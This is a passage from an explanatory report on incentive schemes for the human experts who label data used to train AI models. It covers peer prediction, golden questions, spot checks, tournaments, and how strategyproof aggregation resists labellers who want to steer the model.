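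Their remedy, the peer truth serum, pays for matching a colleague but divides the reward by how common the answer is. In the flaw-review example, a one-dollar reward becomes $5.88 for a match on "flag" and $1.20 for a match on "pass". An expert who finds signs of a flaw then earns $2.53 on average by flagging the report and 69 cents by passing it. An expert who finds none earns $1.06 on average by passing it and 69 cents by flagging it. The honest answer earns more in both cases, even though flags are rare, but the experts could earn even more by all flagging everything. To prevent this, the buyer can measure how common each answer is from the same batch of work. If everyone flags everything, each match is then worth only a dollar, less than the $1.31 that honest work earns on average.

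Faltings and colleagues report that the peer truth serum corrected the bias and increased accuracy by up to 80%. The expected payment was only five cents a worker. They described the payments in simplified terms because they feared workers would misunderstand the formula. They also found that workers considered it difficult and unnatural to predict other people's answers, which the original truth serum requires.

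In *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (2016), Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca developed the rule further and tried it on students who graded each other's work. Lehmann describes the improvement as slight but statistically significant, as it was in a later study of online workers. Participants in both studies learnt the rule's basic features, but Lehmann doubts whether they understood how it worked.

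Another experiment in Lehmann's review comes closest to measuring effort directly. Participants guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the real one. To improve their chances, they could do an extra, unpaid task and then see a marble from the real box. Some participants earned a flat fee, some earned money for a correct guess, and others bet on how many people would give a certain answer. The researchers explained the payments in full but didn't say that honesty was best. People who bet on others' answers did the extra task more often than those on a flat fee, but less often than those paid for a correct guess. Gao and colleagues' game couldn't show this advantage over flat pay, because players got their signal without doing extra work.

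### Do the scores pick out careful people?

Experts who lose money because of bad luck may stop believing that careful work pays. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, argue that a payment rule should be judged on how fair its scores turn out to be, as well as on whether it discourages lying. They call this fairness "measurement integrity" and study it in peer grading, using simulated graders and real data. Like the tests of surrogate scoring on old forecasts, this work can't show whether people would write better reports if their pay depended on the scores.

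The flaw-review example suggests how hard it is to pay experts fairly. Suppose one expert reads every report, while another reads half and passes the rest unread. Under correlated agreement with careful colleagues, the first earns 8.8 cents a report on average and the second earns 4.4. At half an hour each, reading 100 reports takes the careful expert 50 hours. By then, the careful expert has the higher total only about 70% of the time if the buyer makes one random comparison between different reports for each payment, and roughly 80% of the time if the buyer averages over all such comparisons.

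In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several rules on three million peer grades from the online learning platform edX. Scores varied less under correlated agreement than under the other rules, so it is probably one of the fairer choices.

Scores can still be useful for choosing people once they have given many answers. In one group in Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, people's total scores over 60 items correlated at 0.69 with their ability to tell real items from invented ones. Lehmann describes a study that used five peer prediction rules to rank forecasters in old tournaments. Keeping only the top 10% of forecasters slightly improved the combined forecasts in many of the datasets.

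Truth serum did much worse in a study of energy price forecasts, in which experts chose from broad ranges. For the price of oil in Australia, experts who predicted a rise of 11–25% or of more than 50% would have received high scores, while those who predicted 26–50% would have received a negative score. As Lehmann points out, the middle forecast can't be worse than both of its neighbours. An expert paid by these scores would have good reason to think the payments arbitrary.

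### Experts and higher stakes

The energy study doesn't show whether truth serum made experts more honest. A better test is a 2012 survey on questionable research practices, which went to 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities and got 2,155 responses. One group learnt that the researchers would give more to charity if truth serum scored their answers as truthful, and received a link to Prelec's article. The other group learnt only that the researchers would make a donation.

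Admission rates were higher in the truth serum group. The share who said they had stopped collecting data early because they had the result they wanted rose from 15.6% to 22.5%. The share who said they had presented a surprising finding as one they had predicted rose from 27% to 35%. The differences for the other eight practices were too small to rule out chance, including falsifying data, where admissions rose from 0.6% to 1.7%. Lehmann reports that a later survey using the same method had similar results.

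Nobody could check these answers, so the higher figures reflect more honesty only if few people confess to things they haven't done. Lehmann points out that the promise may also have been false, because the researchers expected some psychologists to lie and asked respondents to estimate how many would. The survey also can't separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the donations.

Confessing also takes no effort or expertise. The closest equivalent in AI training would be asking contractors whether they had used a chatbot. Promising them that honest answers earn more might well raise the number who admit it, but more admissions wouldn't show that a doctor had checked a dosage carefully.

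The money in these experiments was also small, from five cents for counting objects to a one-in-three chance of $25. In the flaw-review example, the buyer would need to put between $567 and about $3,000 at stake on each report to cover an expert's time, depending on the peer prediction rule. Such sums would give experts more reason to read carefully, but also more reason to organise a scheme like those Gao and colleagues' players found without talking. In November 2024, Lehmann called the evidence "sparse and generally weak" and advised against using these methods in science, policy or business yet.

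A buyer could run a more relevant test on its own experts. It could pay half of them by correlated agreement and the other half a flat rate with the same average, and give both groups the same instructions about honesty. It could then hide the same 100 serious flaws in the reports each group checks and count how many each group finds. If one group found 60 and the other 80, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The test should last for several pay periods, because experts may behave differently once they have compared earnings.

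## How much effort can bonuses and a few checks buy?

A buyer can also hide known flaws in a batch of reports and pay experts for finding them. This avoids scoring experts against each other and requires only a small set of reports whose correct verdicts the buyer already knows.

Economists call this problem hidden effort. The buyer sees the expert's label but not the care behind it, so a bonus has to depend on something that careful experts achieve more often than careless ones. Accuracy on ordinary reports doesn't work, because an expert who always says "sound" is right 90% of the time and a careful one 89%. Checking more reports makes this worse, because chance is then less likely to hide the careless expert's higher accuracy.

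The remedy is to make half of the test set flawed. An expert who always says "sound" then scores 50% on it, and a careful one scores 85%. Signs of a flaw in the test set now mean an 89% chance of one, up from 47%. Only the test reports count towards the bonus, and experts can't tell which they are, so experts who see such signs in any report can expect to earn more by reporting them honestly.

### Golden questions for preference labels

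Test items of this kind are called golden questions. They are harder to find for preference labels, because careful people disagree. If 60% of careful people prefer the first of two answers, a careful annotator agrees with a careful specialist only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while someone tossing a coin agrees 50% of the time. If 90% prefer the first answer, the careful annotator agrees 82% of the time. A buyer who accepts a 5% risk of error either way needs about 6,800 comparisons with a 60/40 split to tell the careful annotator from the coin-tosser, but only about 20 with a 90/10 split.

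In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues estimated how many of an annotator's labels a specialist would have to re-judge to detect carelessness. For three of four preference datasets, they estimated between 100 and 500 labels, even on optimistic assumptions about what the specialist knows. They point out that a company able to pay for this every week could have the specialists do the labelling instead, but would then need someone to check the specialists.

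*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, requires golden questions to have a clear answer and to look like the rest of the work, so that annotators treat both alike. The paper recommends using several dozen to a hundred, since annotators can cheat a small set more easily. To find them cheaply, the buyer runs an existing reward model over the pairs and keeps those with the highest model confidence. Human experts can then remove the bad ones. On most of six datasets, the model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time among the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence.

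### A pass mark or a price per answer

The simplest contract pays a base fee plus a fixed bonus for passing the test. In the flaw-review example, a careful review takes $50 worth of an expert's time. If $10 of that goes to opening the report and filling in the form, which even an idle expert has to do, the additional effort of reviewing carefully costs $40.

Now give the expert 120 reports, of which 20 are golden questions, half of them flawed. The expert earns a bonus of $5,200 for getting at least 15 of the 20 right, and passes any report they don't read:

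| Share of reports read | Chance of the bonus | Average bonus minus effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93% | $61 |
| 90% | 86% | $138 |
| 80% | 74% | $28 |
| 50% | 28% | −$963 |
| 0% | 0% | $0 |

An expert does better by reading every report than by reading none, but does better still by skipping a tenth of them. The buyer would have to offer more than $6,200 to remove that incentive.

Instead of a pass-or-fail bonus, the buyer could add $700 to the base fee for each golden question answered correctly above ten and deduct $700 for each one short of ten. Ten is the score of someone who always says "sound". A careful expert averages 17 correct answers and so earns an average of $4,900 on top of the base fee, about what the pass-or-fail bonus costs. Each extra tenth of the reports that the expert reads adds $490 to average pay and costs $480 in effort, so the last tenth is as worthwhile as the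 first.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare the company's position with an ideal in which it could see effort directly, and ask how fast the shortfall shrinks as the number of checks, n, grows. With a pass-or-fail bonus it shrinks like 1/√(n log n), and with pay proportional to measured quality it shrinks like 1/n. No other contract can improve on the second rate. Ignoring the constants, which depend on the job, the formulas give:

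| Number of checks | Pass-or-fail bonus | Proportional pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.010 |

Because the constants are missing, values can be compared only within each column. Making ten times as many checks cuts the shortfall to a little over a fifth of its original size with a pass mark, and to a tenth with proportional pay.

The shortfall exists because annotators dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra for the chance of bad luck. Where there is a pass mark, a longer test measures their work more accurately, but annotators respond by reducing their effort towards the level needed to pass, so some risk of failing remains. If an annotator cared only about average pay, a single check would be enough in theory, provided there was no limit on what they could win or lose on it.

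### Ninety annotators and two golden questions

Liu and colleagues tried golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of AI answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine were golden questions. Everyone received £1, plus 50p for getting both golden questions right, and the instructions warned that the question deciding the bonus would look like the others. For half the participants it did. The other half saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. The table gives people's accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs:

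| Type of golden question | Both golden questions right | At least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells people what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden questions separated accurate from inaccurate people somewhat better, but eleven points is less than one question in seven. Two golden questions are also far fewer than the paper recommends. The experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it.

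A more serious weakness is how the researchers picked the questions. For both golden questions, a reward model gave a probability above 99.99% that people would prefer the chosen answer, and another model gave one above 90% for the ordinary questions. One golden question asked how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad, and one answer advised against it while the other explained how. A bonus based on such questions rewards agreement with an existing model on easy cases. Annotators can pass by glancing at the answers or by asking a chatbot, which will seldom be wrong when a reward model gives a probability that high.

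The model can also be wrong when its confidence is high. The reward model that Sodhi and colleagues studied gave the higher score to an attractive web page with broken buttons. If such a pair became a golden question, an expert who tested the buttons would lose the bonus by making the correction that the developer is paying for. The two requirements also conflict, because the pairs that are easiest for a model are not typical of the work.

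For expert work, a buyer would do better to choose questions that existing models get wrong and that specialists agree on after taking their time. The GPQA Diamond filter comes close, since it kept questions that specialists could answer and most outsiders could not. In flaw review, the buyer can plant a mistake in a sound report and so know the answer without consulting a model. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, so it would help to copy the kinds that earlier reviewers missed.

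### Asking the same question twice

A buyer with no golden questions can show annotators some items a second time and compare their answers. Liu and colleagues call this self-consistency monitoring. If an annotator is careful on a share η of the items, and δ is the chance that a careful annotator is so unsure that the second answer amounts to a coin toss, the two answers match with probability

½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

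With δ at 10%, a fully careful annotator gives the same answer 95% of the time, one who is careful on 70% of the items does so 81.5% of the time, and one who guesses at random does so half the time. The method needs no specialist and doesn't penalise people for unusual tastes. In simulated contracts based on four preference datasets, it generally worked better for the company than having a specialist re-judge the labels, especially where most pairs were close calls.

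These results assume that careless people answer at random. In the flaw-review example, careless experts pass every report, so they are 100% consistent. A careful expert whose mistakes vary between readings would give the same verdict on a report twice only 81% of the time. Subtracting the expert's rate of agreement across different reports, as correlated agreement does for two people, would reduce the score of an expert who passes everything to zero. But an expert who flags reports by word count, or saves a chatbot's verdicts and submits them twice, would still look perfectly consistent.

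Preference labels are safer in this respect because the buyer can swap the order of the two answers the second time, so anyone who always picks the first contradicts themselves on every repeat. Hard cases remain a problem even with preference labels. The pathologists who repeated their diagnosis on only 53% of borderline biopsies may have been careful, and a consistency bonus might have led them to keep notes of their first answers.

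### What it costs to pay by comparison

A colleague's verdict can replace the golden questions, but the bonuses become large. Under correlated agreement, careful work earns an average of 0.0882 points a report and idle work earns none. To cover $40 of effort, each point must be worth 40/0.0882, or about $454. If only 1% of the reports were flawed, a point would have to be worth about $4,100. If half were flawed, $163 would be enough, so planting flaws saves money here too.

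The buyer also has to work out what the effort costs without relying on the experts' own figures, which they have an incentive to exaggerate. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) describes a scheme that pays a base fee for each task plus a multiple of the peer score, and uses past results to estimate how large the multiple needs to be.

At $454 a point, pay depends heavily on luck. If the buyer makes one comparison of each kind per report, a careful expert gains $454 on 23% of the reports, loses $454 on 14% and breaks even on the rest. Over 100 reports, careful experts would earn $4,000 on average, and about two-thirds of them would earn between $1,300 and $6,700. Averaging over all pairs of different reports narrows that range to between $2,250 and $5,750.

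Few contractors would take a job that could leave them owing money. The buyer can prevent this by adding $454 to every payment, but then a careful expert receives an average of $494 a report for $40 of effort. *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) gives a similar example. Full effort costs a worker $10 and scores 10 points on average, while 90% effort costs $9 and scores 9.9. The buyer has to pay $10 a point to make the last tenth of the effort worthwhile, so everyone earns about $100. The buyer can't deduct the surplus, because an unlucky worker may score zero and would then owe money.

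Writing off losses at the end of a batch lets experts profit from guessing, even though it looks cheaper for the buyer. Someone who flags 17% of the reports at random scores zero on average, but comes out ahead about half the time by luck. If the buyer cancels their losses, they average about $510 for 100 reports. A careful expert averages about $4,000, which only compensates them for their effort. The buyer would have to raise the stakes by about 14% to make careful work the better choice again.

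*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* warns that a bonus for reaching a certain score can weaken the incentive further. In a batch of two reports, an expert gets the highest possible score when the expert and the colleague both flag the same report and pass the other. A careful, honest expert does this 10.7% of the time. Someone who reads neither report and flags one at random does it 14.1% of the time, so a bonus for the top score would favour the guesser. A moderate pass mark on a longer batch is much safer.

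The paper's general remedy is to turn each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as the binarized rule does for stated probabilities. The simplest version holds one draw for 100 reports, which careful experts would win 54% of the time and idle ones 50%. Because these odds are so close, the prize would have to be about $90,700, and 46% of the careful experts would get nothing. Holding a separate draw for each small group of reports makes pay depend less on luck.

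### Paying by rank

Zhang and Schoenebeck recommend a tournament, in which the buyer pays people according to their rank. No payment is negative, and the buyer knows the total cost in advance. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) analyzes the case where two reviewers judge the same item and the better one earns a bonus. Careful work is worthwhile for a reviewer if the bonus, multiplied by how much care raises the chance of winning it, at least covers the cost of the effort. Under flat pay, the only careful reviewers are those who would be careful without a financial incentive.

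In the flaw-review example, two experts could each review 100 reports and compete for a prize for the higher correlated agreement score. The buyer has to score each of them against other colleagues, because scoring them against each other would give both the same result. If both are careful, each wins half the time. If one flags reports at random instead, that expert wins only about 3% of the time. Flagging at random saves $4,000 of effort but lowers the chance of winning by 47 percentage points, so a prize of $8,600 is enough to deter it. That comes to $4,300 per expert, compared with $49,400 if the buyer added $454 to every payment.

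But the loser has worked for 50 hours and gets only the base fee. A single prize can also be too small to attract anyone. Zhang and Schoenebeck describe a contest in which an $80 prize leads each of ten people to put in $10 worth of effort. Each can expect to win only $8, so they would be better off not taking part. A larger prize would change how hard they work, so the solution is to give prizes to more of the ranks.

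Contests also tempt people to gamble, as they do with forecasts, but Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that adding random noise to the scores can remove this temptation in winner-take-all contests. The noise also weakens the reward for effort, but in their simulations tournaments with noise still cost much less than payments proportional to the score.

### Spot checks with and without peer prediction

A buyer who can afford a few careful re-examinations can pay experts for agreeing with a trusted reviewer on the reports that the reviewer checks. For the unchecked reports, the buyer can pay either a fixed amount or an amount set by peer prediction. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that under certain conditions peer prediction requires more checks than the fixed payment, even though it uses more information.

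In the simple scheme, each expert's pay depends only on their own work. The lowest sufficient rate of checking, p, satisfies

p × (extra pay for care on a checked report) = cost of effort.

An expert whose report is checked might earn $400 more for careful work than for copying a chatbot. If the extra effort costs the expert $40, the buyer has to have 10% of the reports checked to make careful work worthwhile.

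If the buyer also pays for correlated agreement at $454 a point on the unchecked reports, and the whole group copies the chatbot that flags 20% of them, each copier earns $145 on every unchecked report. An expert who starts reading earns only $19, because careful verdicts match the chatbot's less often. The checks have to make up for that loss as well as for the effort, so an expert would start reading only if the buyer checked about 32% of the reports. The buyer would have to check 29% even to make careful work by the whole group pay better than copying by the whole group.

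The theorem applies when experts can all see the same signal without effort, and when agreeing on that signal pays more than honest work would, even if honest work took no effort. Gao and colleagues also assume that the buyer wants as few checks as possible and doesn't mind how much the experts earn. That assumption suits students who grade each other's essays for marks. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, the later journal version, reports that the simple scheme worked well over three years in a large class.

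Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute how much follows from this theorem. They point out that it holds the size of the payments fixed, although a buyer can make do with fewer checks by paying more for each. It also assumes that payments are added up item by item, which rules out tournaments. And they argue that peer prediction unsurprisingly doesn't help if copying pays better than honest work from the start. They accept that the criticism remains strong wherever there are signals that take little effort to get. Chatbots have made such signals far more common since 2016, so a buyer who can't prevent copying or adjust for it should use the simple scheme.

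Xu and colleagues give a peer-based rule a spot check equivalence of 50% if it motivates people as cheaply as checking half of all items against the truth. They simulated a tournament among 50 workers, who each labelled 50 items with one of four possible answers. When workers put in 60% of full effort, correlated agreement was equivalent to checking a little under half the items, and plain output agreement to checking more than 60%.

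With these figures, a buyer would need far less checking, but they come from a favourable setting. The simulated workers always reported what they saw, and the careless ones guessed independently instead of copying the same chatbot. All four answers were fairly common, which helps output agreement, a rule that fails when one answer dominates. Peer-based rules also did badly when effort was low, because they judged workers against careless colleagues. The equivalence of correlated agreement rose as each worker labelled more items, so it is likely to be less useful for small specialist projects.

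### Making rare checks count

Checking reports at random is wasteful when flaws are rare. Five random checks in a batch of 100 include no flawed report 59% of the time. Gao and colleagues suggest making the chance of a check depend on what people report. Among the reports that an expert passed, 10% are flawed if the expert read nothing and 2.4% if the expert was careful. These shares rise to 25% and 7% if the buyer checks only the passed reports that the chatbot had flagged, assuming the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to the expert's. The buyer then learns more about the expert from each check, and checks the reports most likely to need correcting.

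Rarer checks need larger bonuses. If a buyer checks one report in a hundred, careful work has to earn an extra $4,000 on a checked report to cover $40 of effort. *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2016) studies a firm that monitors workers by comparing their answers and can't fine them. Almost never comparing answers is the firm's best policy only if it can commit to revealing the other workers' answers truthfully. If it can hide them, it has to monitor more often. Contractors who have seen projects end without notice may doubt that a company would announce a result that obliged it to pay them $4,000, so a buyer without a record of paying such bonuses would do better to check more often and offer smaller ones.

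## What if an expert wants to steer the model?

Experts who skip reports or copy a chatbot want to save effort. Another expert might read every report carefully, reach a sound conclusion and then submit a different one because they care what the AI learns. Liu and colleagues leave such people out of their model of annotation, which attributes bad labels to tiredness or lack of expertise.

The usual tests for carelessness are unlikely to catch an expert who wants to steer the model. Someone who hides the flaws in one company's reports will give the same verdict when the buyer asks twice, and will answer the golden questions correctly unless they concern that company.

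An expert can hold an unusual opinion and still report it honestly. The three psychiatrists who rated mental-health replies by different standards were all saying what they thought. One of them would be misreporting if they found a reply acceptable but gave it the lowest mark to drag down the average.

### Reasons to steer

*The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their own jobs to AI models. Some graders therefore have a lot to lose if the model does well. A lawyer in that position could mark down sound drafts or favour answers that tell the user to hire a lawyer.

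Other motives are narrower. A psychiatrist may want the model to recommend their own school of therapy, and a cardiologist who advises the maker of a heart valve may want it to play down the valve's risks. Some labellers may have political aims. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ideological motives, inattention and strategic behaviour as reasons to design feedback collection carefully.

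### When the outside gain exceeds the bonus

Suppose the buyer in the flaw-review example pays $454 a point under correlated agreement, enough to cover the effort of careful reading. When an expert finds signs of a flaw, a colleague flags the same report 43% of the time, compared with 17% for reports in general. A flag therefore scores 0.26 points on average and a pass scores −0.26, so hiding the flaw costs the expert about $235. Inventing a flaw in a report that looks sound costs only about $48, so an expert can make AI look unreliable fairly cheaply.

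Whether $235 is enough depends on how much the expert gains from hiding one flag. Suppose an expert owns shares in a company, and a model that overlooked every flaw in its reports would be worth $100,000 to them, with each hidden flag contributing equally to that result. If the training data contain 1,000 verdicts on the company's reports, about 170 should be flags, and hiding one is worth $588. With 5,000 verdicts, hiding one is worth $118, so honesty pays better. An expert who hides flags for this company can stay honest about every other company and keep most of the bonus.

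If colleagues share the interest, peer prediction can pay an expert less for being honest. Suppose a tenth of the reports concern the company, and the colleagues pass all of those but judge the rest carefully. An expert who flags a report about the company then earns about $139 less than one who passes it.

When experts state probabilities, even a small outside interest can change what they report. Suppose the buyer puts $1,800 at stake on a report under the quadratic rule, and the expert would gain $360 from elsewhere if their stated probability moved from 0% to 100%, with smaller moves worth proportionally less. The expert does best by overstating their belief by ten percentage points, which earns them $36 from the outside interest and lowers their expected payment from the buyer by $18. Doubling the stake would reduce the overstatement to five points.

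The buyer can remove an expert's incentive to steer the model if they know exactly what the expert stands to gain. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster, a relative of a banquet hall's owner, whether to hold a ceremony in the park or hire the hall. If the mayor knows the forecaster would get a $50 kickback from the hall, the mayor can pay the forecaster by an ordinary proper scoring rule and deduct $50 whenever the forecast leads the mayor to hire the hall. But a forecaster who expects the deduction has a reason to hide the kickback. Boutilier shows that a buyer who knows the expert's interest only roughly can't guarantee honesty, but can limit the harm by making the payments most sensitive to the forecast near the point where it would change the decision.

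Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that no payment rule with a limited budget can always prevent distortion if the decision depends at all on what the experts believe. In their main example, a city asks experts how likely a severe storm is before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. One expert has ties to a construction company, and another owns property that would lose value if the barriers went up. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the distortion that the city has to expect in the worst case is

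(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n),

where γ is the total size of the experts' outside interests, β is the budget for paying them, ℓ is how strongly the city's spending responds to their average estimate, and n is the number of experts.

Hiring more experts doesn't reduce the distortion if each new expert has the same interest as the rest, because γ in the formula then grows as fast as n. For example, hiring more radiologists won't cancel a fear of automation that all radiologists share. Wüthrich and colleagues add that spreading a fixed budget over more people gives each of them less reason to make an effort.

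Bribes are easier to deter than personal interests. A company that bribes experts has to compensate them for the pay they lose by lying, so a large enough budget for paying experts makes bribery unprofitable and honest reporting possible. All these results assume that the outcome eventually becomes known. Wüthrich and colleagues knew of no peer prediction model that deals with outside interests.

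### A labeller who gains by lying

A labeller can also gain by misreporting when the developer combines several people's preferences, even if pay doesn't depend on the answers. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study algorithms that use each labeller's choices to infer how much that person values each quality of an answer. One of these algorithms then picks the behaviour with the highest total value to all the labellers.

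Their example has two labellers and two possible answers. Say the labellers are doctors, one of whom cares only about caution and the other only about practical detail:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Practical detail | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total value if both doctors are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total value after the first doctor lies | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, the algorithm picks answer A, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. The first doctor can do better by labelling as if practical detail counted against an answer as much as caution counts for it. Answer A then appears to be worth nothing to the first doctor, so the algorithm picks answer B, which is worth 0.75 to the first doctor and nothing to the second.

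A single liar can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one labeller claims to care intensely about a quality that matters to nobody. The resulting model is almost worthless to the group as a whole, but slightly better for the liar than if they had answered honestly.

### The price of a strategyproof rule

A strategyproof rule would remove the temptation to lie, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any such rule may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total value, however much data the developer collects.

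Suppose five experts each have a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other four, and all five value the same compromise at almost 1. The compromise has a total value of almost 5. But under a classic result in voting theory, when there are three or more options, the only rules safe from manipulation are those that follow a single voter, those that only ever consider two of the options, and lotteries between such rules. Following one expert gives a total value of about 1, a fifth of the compromise's value. Choosing between two options fixed in advance can miss the compromise.

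This is a worst case. If the experts mostly agree, following one of them costs little.

### Why a median resists exaggeration

Strategyproof rules can do better when people differ only in how much of one thing they want. Suppose five doctors say how cautious the model should be on a scale from 0 to 100, and their honest answers are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80. The mean is 44 and the median, the middle answer, is 40. If the most cautious doctor says 100 instead of 80, the mean rises to 48. If the scale had no upper limit, that doctor could say 260 and raise the mean to 80. The median stays at 40 in both cases. The doctor can change it only by answering below 40, which would lower it.

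Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to training a model:

1. Estimate from each labeller's choices how much that person values each quality, with a margin of error.
2. For each quality, take the median of the labellers' values.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable values within the margins of error.

The method assumes that the developer knows which qualities matter and that a labeller's satisfaction is a weighted sum of them. It also assumes that the model can have more or less of each quality without affecting the others. The doctors' conflict doesn't meet this last condition, because answer B gained caution by giving up practical detail. When these assumptions hold, and there is plenty of data and an odd number of labellers, the method amounts to a majority vote on whether the model should have more or less of each quality.

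Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate people's values from a limited number of choices. Quadrupling the number of comparisons each labeller makes halves the most that anyone can gain by lying. This holds only if the comparisons cover every kind of behaviour that a lie could bring about, including bad behaviour. Replacing the average with a median also makes the result worse, and this loss shrinks only as the number of labellers grows, so a panel of five specialists may be too small for the method to work well.

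A strategyproof rule gives people no reason to misstate what they want, but they can still misreport what they found. An expert who wants a flawed report to pass can vote "pass". A majority vote among five experts limits the damage. If all five are careful and honest, at least three flag a flawed report 94% of the time. If one always votes "pass", this falls to 82%, and if two do, it falls to 51%.

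### Voting on one pair of answers at a time

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) break the model's behaviour into choices between two answers and settle each choice by a vote. Labellers can say only which answer they prefer, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. In one version, a randomly chosen labeller makes each choice. In theory this can lose almost all the possible value if a few people care intensely about something and most people slightly prefer the opposite. In four sets of real choices, including one from 2,387 people comparing AI answers, it lost only a limited share.

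Ordinary preference labels are also choices between two answers, but the developer then trains the model to produce whichever answer scores highest overall. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this can work like a Borda count, a voting method in which an option earns one point for each option a voter ranks below it. Suppose five lawyers compare four draft contracts. Two rank the drafts A, B, C, D, and three rank them B, A, C, D. Draft B wins by 13 points to 12. If one of A's supporters pretends to like B least, B drops to 11 points and A wins.

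The survey recommends rules that are harder to manipulate, such as choosing the option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Draft B would still win under that rule, because three of the five lawyers prefer it to A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits how much people can gain by misreporting, but doesn't rule out some gain.

### Learning whom to trust

A developer who works with the same people for a long time can give more weight to those who turn out to be right. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to do this:

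1. In each round, which might last a week, every labeller looks at the same pairs of answers and states the probability that the first is better.
2. The developer trains the model on a weighted average of these probabilities. Everyone starts with the same weight.
3. Customers use the model, and their experience shows which answer in each pair was better.
4. The developer multiplies each labeller's weight by 1 − α × (average squared error), where α controls how quickly weights change.

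This is the quadratic scoring rule with influence instead of money as the reward. A labeller who wants as much influence as possible therefore does best by stating their real beliefs. The average shortfall, compared with always trusting the best labeller, shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

The labellers' weights take time to separate, however. Suppose two of five labellers have average squared errors of 0.1 and 0.3. With Hao and Duan's formula for α, the better labeller has almost 12 times as much weight as the other after 100 rounds, but only 2.3 times as much after ten. Some projects are short, such as Katya's first for Mercor, which lasted a few days.

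Hao and Duan assume that labellers want weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues think people are more likely to care about what the final model does. Such a labeller could build up influence by answering honestly on most questions, then use it on the few that matter to them. Suppose they believe there is a 90% chance that the first answer is better but report 10%. If they do this on one pair out of 50, they lose about 0.15% of their weight that week, with five labellers and 100 rounds.

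Whether a median works also depends on the experts' motive. It suits experts who want the result to be close to their own view. But Hao and Duan argue that experts who want the developer to adopt their own number would all converge on the same answer, true or not, so that each has an equal chance of being the median.

### When no answer ever arrives

Hao and Duan's method depends on the customers' later verdict, but in flaw review, customers may never notice the flaws. The developer could instead use the statistical method that estimates the right answers and everyone's reliability together. But Hao and Duan (2026) prove in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that this method isn't strategyproof, because people can appear more reliable by siding with the majority. If most experts share an interest, the method would give more weight to those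 who go along with that interest.

The 2026 paper applies its method to questions whose answers later become known, such as whether a road was congested, which sensors in the road surface can confirm. The method tolerates some mistakes in these answers. If at most 5% are wrong, labellers gain most by stating probabilities within five percentage points of what they believe. But the mistakes must be unrelated to what the labellers report. This condition would fail if customers were fooled by the same polished errors as the experts.

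Spot checks could provide the missing answers. If the buyer checks reports at random and updates the experts' weights only after a check, experts still maximise their expected weight by reporting honestly, but the buyer learns more slowly. In Hao and Duan's simulation with five labellers and 20 questions a round, the best labeller's share of the total weight rose above 90% within 500 rounds. Those 500 rounds contain 10,000 questions with known answers, far more than a buyer of specialist reviews could afford to check.

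### Disclosure, balanced panels and limits on influence

Asking experts to disclose their interests is easy, and it lets the buyer avoid assigning a cardiologist reports on a valve whose maker they advise. Disclosure works best for interests that leave records, such as shares and consulting fees. A commitment to a school of therapy is harder to declare, and a fear of automation may be so common that the buyer learns nothing when an expert declares it. Experts who expect to lose work by disclosing an interest may also hide it. Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Mechanical Turk lie about their background or experience to qualify for better-paid tasks.

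A buyer can balance a panel without knowing exactly how large each expert's interest is. If two experts overstate a risk by ten points and two understate it by ten, their errors cancel out in the average. But the buyer has to know which interests to balance, and giving half the seats to supporters of a theory that few specialists accept may give it far too much weight. Balance is also hard when a whole profession has the same interest. Retired specialists might help, since they have less to lose from automation.

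Limits on each person's share of the data are the easiest of the three to enforce. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a model trained on pooled labels serves people exactly as well as a rule that picks a random labeller for each question and follows that person's choice. An expert who provides 30% of the labels on a subject therefore has 30% of the say on it. The limits have to apply to each subject separately, because someone who provides 1% of all the data could still provide every label on a rare disease.

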